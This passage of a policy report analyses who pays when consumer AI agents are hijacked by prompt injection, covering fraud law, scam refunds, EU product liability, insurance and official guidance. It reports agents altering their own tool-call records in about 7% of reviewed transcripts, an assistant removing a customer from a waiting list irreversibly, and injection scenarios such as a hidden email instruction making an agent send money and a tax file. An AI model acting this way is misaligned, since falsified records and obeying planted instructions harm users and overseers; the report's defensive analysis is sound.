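Online fraud therefore grew by more than in-store fraud fell. The dollar figures probably overstate how many criminals moved online, because online shopping was growing too. *Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) found that the rate of remote fraud on debit cards rose gradually over a decade, without the surge that many other countries saw after adopting chips. Merchants had generally been liable for remote fraud before 2015, and the new rule did not change that.

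Later figures for debit cards are less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) reports that the counterfeit fraud rate on networks such as Visa's and Mastercard's had not declined by 2021. An update from the Kansas City Fed puts the rate at $8.00 per $10,000 in 2023, slightly lower than in 2021. In-person debit fraud of all kinds on those networks cost $14.20 per $10,000, compared with about 70 cents for all cards in the European Economic Area. Visa's figures could also be accurate, since they include credit cards and end in 2019.

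Part of the gap with Europe probably comes from PINs. Outside the United States, customers often enter a PIN when they use a chip card, but US banks strongly preferred signatures, which do little to stop a thief with a stolen card. Gerdes and colleagues found that fraud in 2015 cost $3.99 per $10,000 on in-person payments and cash withdrawals with a PIN, and $12.78 on in-person payments without one. The 2015 rule gave merchants a strong reason to buy terminals but gave banks much less reason to require PINs.

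Banks' share of debit fraud losses fell from 59.8% in 2011 to 28.3% in 2023, while merchants' share rose from 38.3% to 49.9%, according to the Federal Reserve's *Regulation II (Debit Card Interchange Fees and Routing)*. Cardholders' share rose from about 2% to about 22%. The 1978 limits were still in force, so some of this increase may come from claims that customers filed too late or banks rejected.

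### Refunds for people tricked into paying

The 1978 US law covers payments that the customer didn't authorise, but in many scams the victim makes the payment, for example to a criminal posing as a builder. In 2023 British banks also had to refund unauthorised payments, but for scams they had only a voluntary code. Banks that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' scam losses that year, while the others repaid 17%, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee.

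In October 2024 the UK's Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) made refunds mandatory for most domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank normally has to pay within five business days, and the bank that received the money covers half of the refund. The victim's bank may refuse a customer who was not careful enough, unless the customer was vulnerable. Making receiving banks pay half was the bigger change, since they had rarely paid before, even though they were well placed to notice accounts that criminals were using.

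Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (July 2026), commissioned by the PSR, found that monthly scam losses were about 21% lower in the first year of the rule than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five banks that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by between 52% and 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. One firm outside the voluntary code said its new liability had led the chief executive to order a review of its fraud controls, and that its losses were about half what it had forecast.

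The PSR also began publishing each large bank's scam figures in October 2023, a year before refunds became mandatory. Banks used the figures to compare themselves with one another, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that publication changed their fraud prevention or led customers to switch banks. Having to refund victims seems to have influenced the banks much more than having their figures published.

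The evaluation had no control group, because the refund rule applied to every bank at once. Unusually high fraud rates also tend to fall back towards the average, so some of the worst banks would probably have improved anyway. But scams might have increased without the rule, as criminals got better AI tools. The data also leave out many investment scams, which victims can take 18 months to report.

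Banks spent an extra £44–56 million a year on prevention, handling claims and compliance, which leaves a net benefit of £17–29 million. But losses from international scams, which the rule doesn't cover, rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused all of that increase, and scams that take longer to come to light fell as much as the others, the result ranges from a net cost of £4 million to a net benefit of £8 million. The rule clearly made domestic payments safer, but its overall benefit to society is less certain.

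There is little sign so far that expecting refunds has made customers careless, as banks had worried it would. Banks rejected only about 3% of claims by value for lack of caution and 0.5% for dishonesty, though some found the caution test hard to apply. However, only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew about the rule, so it couldn't have made most of them careless.

In the rule's first 18 months, victims got back 88% of the money they lost to scams it covers, or £316 million, according to the PSR (2026). Frontier Economics puts the share at 65% when scams outside the rule are included, up from 54% before the rule. Many scams begin on social media or by telephone, but the companies that run those services pay nothing under the rule. The PSR plans to publish data on which platforms criminals use to find their victims.

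### Making companies report breaches

A law can also impose costs on a careless company without making it compensate anyone. Since July 2003, California has required companies to tell residents when an outsider obtains certain unencrypted personal data about them. Sending the notices costs money and the news can drive customers away, so companies have a reason to prevent breaches. They can avoid the duty by encrypting the data. In *State Data Breach Notification Laws*, Schneier describes such laws as a way to reduce externalities. Anderson adds that they helped create a market for cyber-insurance, because writing to five million customers is expensive enough to interest insurers.

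Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft*, used reports of identity theft that the FTC received from 2002 to 2009. States passed their laws at different times, so the researchers could compare what happened in a state after it passed a law with what happened in states that had none yet. In simplified form, their model is

$$Y_{st} = \beta\,\text{Law}_{st} + \alpha_s + \gamma_t + \text{other factors}$$

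Here $Y_{st}$ is the rate of identity theft in state $s$ at time $t$, and $\text{Law}_{st}$ is 1 if the state has a law in force and 0 otherwise. The term $\alpha_s$ allows for lasting differences between states, and $\gamma_t$ allows for changes that affect the whole country. The effect of the law is $\beta$.

The laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an estimated 6.1% on average. Breaches caused at most 35% of known identity theft, so this is about 2% of all known identity theft. An earlier version of the study also found a reduction of about 2%, but it was not statistically significant, according to iTnews' *Do data breach notification laws lower the risk of ID theft*.

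The true effect could be larger. Notices may prompt people to report thefts they would otherwise have missed, which would hide some of the benefit. States without a law could also benefit from other states' laws. In 2005, for example, the data broker ChoicePoint first notified about 35,000 Californians of a breach, then about 110,000 people elsewhere after a public outcry. The true effect could also be smaller, because victims often don't know how a thief got their details, and states that passed laws early may have been fighting identity theft in other ways.

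An average can also hide large differences between breach notification laws. All 50 states now have one, but they differ in who can enforce them and when a company must report a breach. Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, whose abstract Public Citizen posted, argues that researchers have too often treated these laws as if they all did the same thing.

### Security rules by contract

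The card networks also tell merchants how to protect card data. In December 2004 they published a common standard, PCI DSS, which most merchants must follow under their contracts with the banks that process their card payments. If a merchant is breached, the networks can charge its bank, which usually passes the charge on to the merchant. The standard forbids keeping a card's security code after the payment has gone through and requires protection against known flaws such as SQL injection.

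This method can work quickly and across borders, since a shop that wants to take cards has little choice but to accept the terms. It is less clear how well the certificates measure security. The payment processor Heartland passed its assessment in 2008, the same year thieves were inside its network. Visa later removed Heartland from its list of compliant companies and maintained that no breached company had been fully compliant at the time. If a breach counts as a sign of non-compliance, nobody can use breaches to judge whether the standard works. The contracts did impose a real cost, since Heartland agreed in 2010 to pay up to $60 million to banks that had issued Visa cards.

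The networks wrote the standard to protect card payments. They have much less reason to protect a customer's medical records or private messages, which criminals can't use to make a counterfeit card.

### Why US software makers rarely pay

These rules mostly put the cost on banks, merchants or companies that hold data, and seldom on the company that wrote the faulty software. When customers try to sue that company, the licence they accepted usually promises little about quality and limits damages, often to the price of the software. In 2000 the Washington State Supreme Court upheld such a limit against Mortenson, a construction company whose bid for a project was about $1.95 million too low because of a bug in software made by Timberline.

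A licence doesn't bind people who never accepted it, such as the owners of the websites that Mirai's attack on Dyn knocked offline. But in most US states, the economic loss rule usually stops people from suing for negligence if they lost only money and suffered no injury or property damage. Courts adopted the rule to avoid unlimited liability, since one mistake can cost thousands of strangers money. Software flaws often cause this kind of loss. A victim who gets past the rule still has to prove that the flaw caused the loss, even though a criminal was the immediate cause.

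The FTC can act even if no victim sues. In 2012 it sued the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems hackers had broken into three times in 2008 and 2009. The FTC said the hackers had obtained more than 619,000 card numbers and caused over $10.6 million in fraud. In August 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed that the FTC could treat poor data security as an unfair business practice. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause substantial harm that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits.

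Wyndham settled that December without paying a fine and agreed to 20 years of security obligations, including yearly assessments based on the card industry's standard. In 2018 another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical testing company, because the order required reasonable security without defining it. The FTC can make individual companies improve their security, but consumers can't sue for compensation under the FTC Act.

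In March 2023 the Biden administration proposed making software companies liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions, while protecting those that followed recognised secure methods. The proposal needed legislation, which Congress had not passed by the time the administration left office.

### The case against liability

One objection is that liability slows innovation, because a company that must pay for the harm may hold back a worthwhile product. The payment rules offer limited evidence on this. Most British banks have absorbed the cost of scam refunds so far, but Frontier Economics considers the long-term effects on competition and innovation uncertain.

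Liability can also favour large software companies, which can spread the cost of lawyers, insurance and audits over millions of customers. The same cost might close a small company, and volunteers who give their code away have no revenue to cover it. OpenSSL, free encryption software that protected a large part of the web, was receiving only about $2,000 a year in donations when researchers found the Heartbleed flaw in it in 2014. The 2023 proposal would have put responsibility on companies that build free components into commercial products, rather than on the volunteers who write them. This seems the right approach, but it doesn't help people who install a complete free program themselves, as many OpenClaw users do.

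Lawsuits are also slow and expensive, as the FTC's case against D-Link showed, and they can depend on technical questions that a jury has trouble judging. Clear standards could prevent many disputes because companies would know what they had to do, but a company might then do only the minimum even when its product needed more.

The British refund rule avoids most of this expense because the victim doesn't have to show which security measure failed. The bank pays, recovers half from the other bank, and has its own reasons to find out what went wrong. Each claim is also capped at £85,000. The rule works because a stolen payment has an exact value, unlike a copied tax return or private conversation. A similar rule for data loss would probably need a fixed payment per victim, which would be too much for some people and far too little for others.

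## Who pays when a consumer agent is hijacked today?

Suppose a hidden instruction in an email hijacks a user's agent, which then spends $2,000 of the user's money and sends the attacker a tax file. In the United States, the user would probably get the money back if the agent paid by credit card, but might not if it paid by bank transfer. No rule guarantees compensation for the tax file. No court appears to have ruled on a hijacked consumer agent, so these are predictions based on laws that predate such agents.

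### If the agent paid by credit card

The $50 limit on a cardholder's loss covers only "unauthorized use". US law defines this as use by someone who lacks "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and from which the cardholder gets no benefit. The bank that issued the card has to prove that the person who used it had authority.

The user gave the attacker no actual authority, so a bank that wanted to refuse a refund would have to argue apparent authority, which exists when someone's own behaviour leads others to reasonably believe that another person may act for them. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to spend no more than $500, but the associate charged about $5,300. An Alabama appeals court held that the $50 limit on liability for unauthorised charges didn't apply, because the cardholder had handed over the card voluntarily.

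A bank could say that a person who connects a card to an agent has done the same thing. This argument is weak if the attacker runs the shop that took the payment, because the attacker knew the user had approved nothing. It is stronger if an honest shop sold gift cards to an agent that had often bought things there for the same customer. Even then, the associate in the Alabama case chose to overspend, while here a stranger took control of the agent.

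The user would probably get a refund in either case. The large card networks promise cardholders "zero liability" for unauthorised purchases, and the bank can often recover the money from the merchant. But if no attacker is involved and the agent books the wrong $2,000 flight by mistake, the user has received something for the money and may have to rely on the airline's cancellation policy.

### If the agent paid by bank transfer

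In the US, Regulation E covers most electronic transfers. It treats a transfer as unauthorised if it was started by "a person other than the consumer without actual authority" and the consumer got no benefit from it. But the transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave that person the card, code or other means of access. The official commentary gives the example of a family member or co-worker who takes more than the consumer allowed. The consumer bears the whole loss unless they had already told the bank to stop accepting transfers from that person.

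The result for a hijacked agent therefore depends on who started the transfer:

| Who started the transfer | Result for the $2,000 |
|---|---|
| The user, with software as a tool | No refund |
| The agent's maker, using access that the user gave it | No refund, unless the user had already told the bank to stop |
| The attacker, through the agent | Refund of at least $1,500 if the user reports it within 60 days of the statement |

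A model law on electronic contracts, adopted by nearly every US state, supports the first reading. Under it, a person is generally bound by what their software agrees to, even if they never looked at the deal. The second reading fits the way some agents get access. At Muse's launch, Meta said it would add support for the password manager 1Password, so that Muse could use a person's existing logins. A user who lets an agent log in to their bank has arguably given someone else the means of access.

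The third reading seems best when the attacker chose both the recipient and the amount. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's commentary on its regulation, a transfer is already unauthorised if a thief obtained the means of access by fraud, and a hijacker gets the same result without seeing the password. A bank would reply that the rule requires the thief to have obtained the means of access. The Bureau could settle the question by adding an example to its commentary.

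Asking the user to approve a payment can stop some thefts, but it can also leave the user to pay for those it doesn't stop. If a forged invoice leads the user to tap "approve", the bank can say that the user started the payment, as in an ordinary scam, and US law usually gives scam victims no refund.

Wire transfers are riskier still, because Regulation E doesn't cover them. The customer often bears the loss if the bank followed a reasonable security procedure that both had agreed on.

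British banks must normally refund payments that the customer didn't consent to, as well as many scam losses. Losses from a hijacked agent could fall between these rules if a bank argued that the user had consented in advance and that nobody had deceived the user personally. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulator, has warned that companies building agents may need its authorisation, according to *Deliverance AI says banks stay accountable when their AI agents fail* (Constantin, 2026). When an authorised company starts a payment from a customer's bank account, the bank refunds the customer first and can recover the money from that company if it was at fault. If the FCA put agent makers in this category, they would bear some of the loss.

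### If the agent used a one-time card number

Some banks and payment companies issue card numbers that work for a single purchase, often with a spending limit. The law usually treats such a number like the account behind it, so the credit-card rule applies if it is linked to a credit card and Regulation E applies if it is linked to a current account.

A number issued for a $150 pair of shoes can't pay a $2,000 bill, and a thief who copies it after the purchase can't use it. But if the agent can request new numbers without asking the user, a hijacker can make it request one for $2,000. The bank's records would then show a number created for that purchase, which looks like good evidence that the user wanted it.

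Several companies have designed payment systems that would record more precisely what a user authorised. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that most were immature in early 2026. The Agent Payments Protocol, for example, had no widely adopted reference implementation. The Machine Payments Protocol, from the payment companies Stripe and Tempo, was the most mature and was already operating. Some of these systems settle in digital currencies, where a completed payment generally can't be reversed and there is no card issuer to ask for a refund.

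### What banks and card networks say

Mastercard's *Building trust and security in agentic commerce* acknowledges that when agents act for users, "traditional assumptions around intent, authentication, and liability no longer hold". Mastercard writes payment rules, but this statement doesn't tell customers who will pay when an agent is hijacked. The card networks could shift losses as they did for chip cards in 2015, for instance by making the merchant's bank pay when a shop accepts an agent's order without proof of the user's approval.

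On September 22, 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB jointly warned that shopping agent technology was advancing faster than consumer protections, according to The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). In their report, the banks wrote that customers "are not sure whether they will be protected". They also warned that agents may enter customers' card details directly into websites, or steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protection.

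The banks want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase. This would help them investigate disputed payments, because today an agent's order can look the same as its owner's. The banks have an interest in this, since they pay many refunds and would lose business if agents favoured other ways of paying. But they will also have to decide the first disputes, and customers can't be expected to know who pays if the banks don't.

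British guidance from March 2026 covers agents used by businesses rather than consumers. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, told businesses that they are responsible for what their agents do, even if someone else designed them, according to Taylor Wessing (2026). The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* tells businesses to train agents to respect customers' legal rights and to test them before use. RPC's *CMA guidance on complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding. The guidance would help a customer misled by a shop's agent, but it doesn't address a customer whose own agent emptied their account.

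### The tax file and the terms of use

For the copied tax file, the user has to look to the agent's maker for compensation. The first obstacle is the contract.

OpenClaw uses the MIT licence, a standard free software licence that provides the program "as is" and excludes any liability for its developers. OpenAI's general consumer terms of December 2024 and Meta's general terms of January 2025 both limited the company's liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous twelve months. Those terms predate dots and Muse, but if the same limit applies to them, a user on a free plan could recover at most $100, and one who pays $20 a month could recover up to $240. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues (2026) note in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business contracts similarly capped liability at twelve months of fees,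 with some exceptions.

US courts often enforce such limits. In the UK, a term must be fair to bind a consumer. RPC's *CMA publishes draft revised guidance on unfair contract terms* lists liability caps among the terms likely to get closer scrutiny now that the CMA has stronger enforcement powers. The CMA published the final guidance on July 22, 2026, according to Clarke Willmott's *CMA updates guidance on unfair contracts terms*.

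Meta changed the terms for its Muse agent after talks with the CMA that began weeks before the agent's British launch on November 24, according to Radar Digital's *Meta Muse arrives in the UK after changes required by the CMA* (2026). The CMA called the new terms fairer but did not say which clauses had changed, so it's unclear whether a user whose agent is hijacked would recover more of their losses. But the episode shows that a regulator can get better terms for everyone in a few weeks, which no single customer could do.

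### Suing for negligence

To win a negligence claim, the user would have to show that the maker failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused a harm the law recognises.

Reasonable care can't mean stopping every prompt injection. Mick McNeil, whose company Deliverance AI sells banks a system for controlling agents, told Constantin that "no vendor can honestly promise to catch every injection". A maker would quote statements like this in its defence. The user would have a stronger case if they named a simple precaution that the maker left out, such as asking before the agent sends an attachment to a new address.

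Permissions complicate the question of who pays. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse also gave the buyer the seller's address, according to *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026). In such a case, the maker could say that its product did only what the user's general permission allowed.

Showing enough harm to sue is another difficulty. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court considered 8,185 people whom a credit bureau had wrongly flagged as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. The Court let the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses sue for damages, but not the other 6,332, because a risk of future harm was not enough. Someone whose tax file has reached a criminal is closer to the first group. But they may have lost nothing yet, and the economic loss rule can block a negligence claim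 for purely financial losses.

If a thief later files a false tax return in the user's name, the maker can point out that the same Social Security number may have leaked from other companies. The evidence of what the agent did is usually in the maker's own logs, which may be unreliable. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation of a break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In about 7% of the transcripts investigators reviewed, agents had altered what their tool calls returned.

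The closest decision so far is a 2024 ruling in which a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot gave wrong advice about refunds for bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The ruling makes it harder for Meta or OpenAI to blame the software, but a bank could use the same reasoning to hold users responsible for agents they chose.

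In California, if a business's lack of reasonable security lets someone steal certain unencrypted data, including a name with a Social Security number, each affected resident can claim roughly $100 to $800 without proving any loss. Lawmakers had database break-ins at companies in mind, so a court would first have to decide whether the law also covers an agent emailing its own user's file.

European data protection law may offer more, because it allows compensation for distress as well as financial loss. After hackers published tax and other data that Bulgaria's revenue agency held on millions of people, the EU's highest court ruled in 2023 that a well-founded fear of misuse can be enough for compensation, and that the organisation holding the data must prove its security was appropriate. A user whose agent had leaked a tax file could rely on both points, provided the court found the maker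 responsible for how the agent handled that file.

### The EU's new product liability rules

A new EU directive will make it easier to sue the makers of defective software, but it probably won't help with the $2,000 or the tax file. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and covers both installed and online software. The victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless.

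A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take cybersecurity requirements into account, so weak security can be a defect. The maker can't avoid liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the defect, or limit its liability in the terms of use. The maker has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, but researchers have been publishing prompt injections since 2022.

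A maker could still argue that people aren't entitled to expect perfect resistance to hijacking, especially if it warned them. A court would probably look at the whole product. An agent that occasionally follows instructions in a malicious email may be safe enough if it can't send files without approval, but may not be if it can send anything to anyone.

The directive also lets a court order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this was likely.

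Coverage depends on the type of damage:

| Result of the hijacking | Does the directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| Physical injury, or psychological harm that doctors recognise | Yes |
| Deleted family photographs | Yes |
| Deleted work files | No |
| $2,000 of stolen money | Probably not, because it is a purely financial loss |
| A copied tax file | No, because a breach of privacy is not enough by itself |

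A person whose agent deletes their photographs therefore has a much better claim than one whose agent sends them to a blackmailer. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. That probably protects the volunteers behind OpenClaw, but a company that builds OpenClaw into a product it sells can still be liable.

Member states have until the same day, December 9, to put the directive into national law. If a state is late, a consumer there generally can't use the directive directly against a private company and must rely on the 1985 rules, which leave it unclear whether software is a product.

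### What insurance covers

Home insurance does little to replace stolen money. The standard US homeowner's policy typically pays up to $500 for unauthorised use of a card, and excludes use by anyone the owner has entrusted with it. An insurer could argue, as a bank could, that the user had entrusted the card to the agent. Some people also buy identity theft cover, which mainly pays for sorting out the damage.

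Insurance for the companies that make or use agents matters more, because an insurer that expects to pay for hijackings can charge careless companies higher premiums. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers hardly do this yet. Most of the risk falls under ordinary cyber and liability policies that don't mention agents and aren't priced for them. Insurers have begun adding exclusions in response. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies.

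Insurers usually price a new risk by selling a little cover, counting the claims and adjusting the premium. Suppose a hijacking costs $2,000 and affects one user in 1,000 each year. A fair premium would be $2 plus the insurer's costs. But an insurer that covered 3,000 people for a year would have about a 5% chance of seeing no claims, and might conclude that the risk was close to zero. Covering more people would fix this if agents stayed the same. But Trout and colleagues say the length of tasks that agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so last year's claims come from less capable agents than the ones insured now.

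Many hijackings can also happen at once. If a million customers pay $2 each, the insurer collects $2 million, but it owes $100 million if one malicious email hijacks 5% of their agents. House fires rarely happen all at once, but hijackings could, because three companies supply the models for more than 80% of agent deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. They advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses caused by a failure at one of these suppliers. This is prudent, but the exclusion might apply to a mass hijacking through a weakness in a popular model.

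The paper proposes a shared database of incidents, mandatory disclosure of severe ones, and premiums based partly on how well an agent performs in security tests. It says these and other measures could make billions of dollars of insurance cover achievable by 2030. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks and several others work for insurers, so their optimism about the market is unsurprising. Their account of the missing data is more persuasive because it reflects badly on their own industry.

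Hua and colleagues suggest a kind of guarantee that needs no claims history. A maker promises that its agent will keep to a definite rule, and puts up money in advance:

1. The maker registers the rule, such as "no payment above $500" or "no data sent to anyone outside this list", and deposits a reserve. It records both on a public ledger so that it can't quietly change them.
2. As the agent works, software records each tool call and sends the user a signed fingerprint of the record. Any later change to the record would no longer match the fingerprint.
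3. A user who thinks the agent broke the rule files a claim and pays a deposit, which discourages false claims.
4. The maker has three days to hand over the record. An independent verifier checks it against the fingerprints and then against the rule.
5. If the agent broke the rule, or the maker doesn't produce a matching record, the user receives a fixed payment from the reserve.

In the $2,000 case, a $500 payment limit would entitle the user to compensation without anyone having to establish whether a hijacking, a mistake or an ordinary flaw was to blame. The list of permitted recipients would likewise entitle the user to compensation for the tax file, and a fixed payment would avoid a dispute over what a private document is worth. The maker could not avoid paying by blaming prompt injection.

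The researchers tested the checks on three sets of agent tasks. The checks caught at least one violation in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, and in 79.8% when the agent recorded approvals and other key facts in a structured form. They wrongly reported a violation 6.7% and 7.4% of the time, respectively. If only one run in 1,000 contained a real violation and users challenged every run, false findings would outnumber true ones by about a hundred to one. Most users would presumably file a claim only after noticing something wrong, which would make the ratio far better, but users who never learn of a violation, such as a stranger obtaining their tax file, would not file one.

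The scheme also assumes that the maker installs the recording software honestly. It can enforce only rules that a program can check, which excludes instructions like "Don't buy anything I wouldn't want." Makers would have to volunteer, and a maker whose terms already limit its liability to $100 has little reason to promise more unless customers or regulators ask for it.

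## What are regulators, rivals and platforms demanding of agent makers?

Users who lose money or files to a hijacked agent have few reliable claims against its maker, so lawsuits give makers little reason to fix security quickly. Regulators, employers, app stores and the websites that agents visit put pressure on makers. The binding rules mostly cover software or AI in general. Official guidance deals with prompt injection directly, but it is voluntary, and governments wrote most of it for organisations. Customers and outside researchers push makers to fix ordinary software flaws, but buyers still can't compare how well agents resist hijacking.

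### How far EU rules reach

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates products, including any remote processing that the maker designed and that the product needs in order to work. If a company sells a phone app in the EU that controls an agent in the cloud, as Muse's app does, the Act therefore probably covers the cloud part too. It probably doesn't cover an agent that people reach only through a website, which looks more like a service than a product. The Act's main duties also don't apply to free software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably leaves out OpenClaw in its basic form.

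When those duties take effect in December 2027, makers will not be allowed to sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A literal reading could rule out every general-purpose agent, because OpenAI and Meta say that prompt injection will sometimes succeed. Regulators are unlikely to go that far. They could instead treat each working attack as a vulnerability to fix, and ask whether the maker had limited the damage an attack could do, which the Act also requires. Regulators would then judge makers more on their permission checks and sandboxes than on how often attacks succeed.

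The EU's AI Act addresses the problem more directly but covers fewer products. It requires resistance to inputs designed to make a model go wrong, but only in "high-risk" systems, such as those used for hiring or credit scoring. An agent that sorts mail and buys shoes normally isn't classed as high-risk. The Act also requires developers of the most powerful models to test them against attack and protect them, but these duties target large-scale dangers and theft of the model rather than harm to individual users, such as the theft of a tax return.

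Several laws also set deadlines for reporting incidents. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a 2026 survey in which OWASP tracked 42 regulatory instruments in ten jurisdictions. The deadlines are short, but a hijacked mailbox would rarely trigger them:

| Rule | Deadline | Would one hijacked mailbox count? |
|---|---|---|
| DORA (EU, financial firms) | 4 hours | Only as part of a major incident at a financial firm |
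| NIS2 (EU, important sectors) | 24 hours for an early warning | Only as part of a significant incident at a covered organisation |
| RAISE Act (New York, frontier models) | 72 hours | Probably not |
| SB 53 (California, frontier models) | 15 days | Probably not |

The Cyber Resilience Act's own 24-hour warning rule is a better fit because it applies when attackers are exploiting a flaw in a product, even if the losses are small. It could give regulators a count of real attacks, which the public doesn't have, but only if makers treat a successful prompt injection as an exploited flaw.

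### Investigations, audits and China's warnings

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, CBS News reported in October 2026. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. These demands concern AI products generally. A hijacked agent could count as a safety incident, but the FTC has not announced any rule or case on agent security.

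The FTC would find a deception case easier than a case about weak security alone, as its suit against D-Link showed. Meta and OpenAI have published detailed descriptions of how their agents contain attacks. If one of them were false, the FTC could act without tracing a theft to a particular email.

Outside audits may arrive sooner. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know what the standards require. If the standards include tests of agents against adaptive attacks, and the auditors publish the results, customers could learn how well the agents resist such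 attacks. However, the commitments are voluntary, and neither Perplexity nor the OpenClaw project is among the six.

In March 2026, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, received notices warning them against installing OpenClaw on office computers, Bloomberg reported. The notices addressed the risk of giving an agent wide access, but they mainly protected workplaces and did not require any change to the program. Official attitudes were mixed, since Shenzhen's Longgang district was proposing subsidies for companies building on OpenClaw at about the same time.

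### What the official guidance asks for

The most detailed official advice on agents is the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which it wrote with CISA, the US National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. NSA (2026) announced it on April 30. The six agencies name prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models. In one of their examples, a phishing email causes an agent monitoring a mailbox to download malware.

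Their main recommendation is that organisations use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad or unrestricted access. They also advise organisations to consider whether they need an agent at all, because simplifying or dropping a repetitive task may be safer than automating it.

For developers, the agencies recommend filters against prompt injection and a clear order of priority among instructions, but they expect such input controls to work only partially. They therefore want several layers of protection, including:

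- a separate cryptographic identity for each agent, with only the permissions its task needs;
- human approval before an agent moves from a low-risk task to a riskier one;
- permission checks at the time of each action, since a check made only at start-up can leave access open after circumstances change;
- logs that the agent can't alter;
- safe defaults, so that an uncertain agent stops and asks a person.

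The agencies also want standard, plainly worded tool descriptions. A model chooses tools partly from their descriptions, and the agencies warn that it more often picks tools with persuasive ones. Someone who writes a malicious skill could use this to get an agent to choose it.

Muse's isolated cell, surrogate tokens and Sentinel checkpoint follow several of these recommendations. But Meta also encourages people to connect their whole mailbox to Muse, which is a sensitive task. The guidance is also hard to apply at home. A company can assign staff to model threats, review permissions and watch logs, but home users would have to do this themselves, when they wanted an agent to save them time on email.

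CISA (2026) also addressed its summary of the guidance to organisations. Official advice for individuals came in August, the day after Australia's ABC News reported that an AI assistant had booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) told individuals to limit agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, avoid giving them broad access, and review and approve their actions. The incident was a mistake rather than an attack, but these limits would also reduce the harm if an agent were hijacked.

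Someone who followed this advice would not use a consumer agent for much of what its maker advertises. The advice may be sensible, but it leaves users to make the product safe by giving up its main benefits, and it puts little direct pressure on the maker unless many people follow it.

NIST could eventually have more influence on products. In January 2026 it asked for comments on agent security, specifically mentioning indirect prompt injection. In February it started an initiative on agent standards, which covers industry standards, open protocols, and research on agents' security and identity. NIST's standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts often adopt them, and a court can use them to decide what reasonable care means. The FTC order against LabMD failed partly because nobody had defined reasonable security, which a standard can do.

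Industry guidance from the Frontier Model Forum spreads responsibility more widely, assigning duties to model developers, companies that deploy agents, tool suppliers, websites that agents visit, and users. This division is realistic because each party can prevent something the others can't, but it also makes it easy for each to expect someone else to do more, as Varian's model of shared effort predicts. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

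### Bug bounties

Meta's bug bounty for Muse began as a private programme and opened to everyone on launch day, Sheasha says. The top reward for any flaw is $300,000, and a separate reward pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection. Meta's voluntary reward for prompt injections is one of the few forms of pressure on agent makers that directly target the hijacking of consumer agents.

The size of the reward suggests Meta doesn't expect researchers to find successful injections every day. But $130,000 is a maximum, and Meta decides which reports qualify. The number of valid reports and the amounts paid would be much better evidence of how hard Muse is to hijack.

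A bounty also has to compete with what criminals could earn from an attack. If an attack stole an average of $20 (an invented figure) from each person it reached, it would bring in $130,000 after reaching 6,500 people, or about 0.26% of Muse's estimated daily users in mid-October. Most researchers would never consider selling an attack to criminals, and criminals risk prison and may find that Meta blocks the attack after a few victims. The bounty therefore works better at recruiting honest people to look for flaws than at dissuading those who have already decided to steal.

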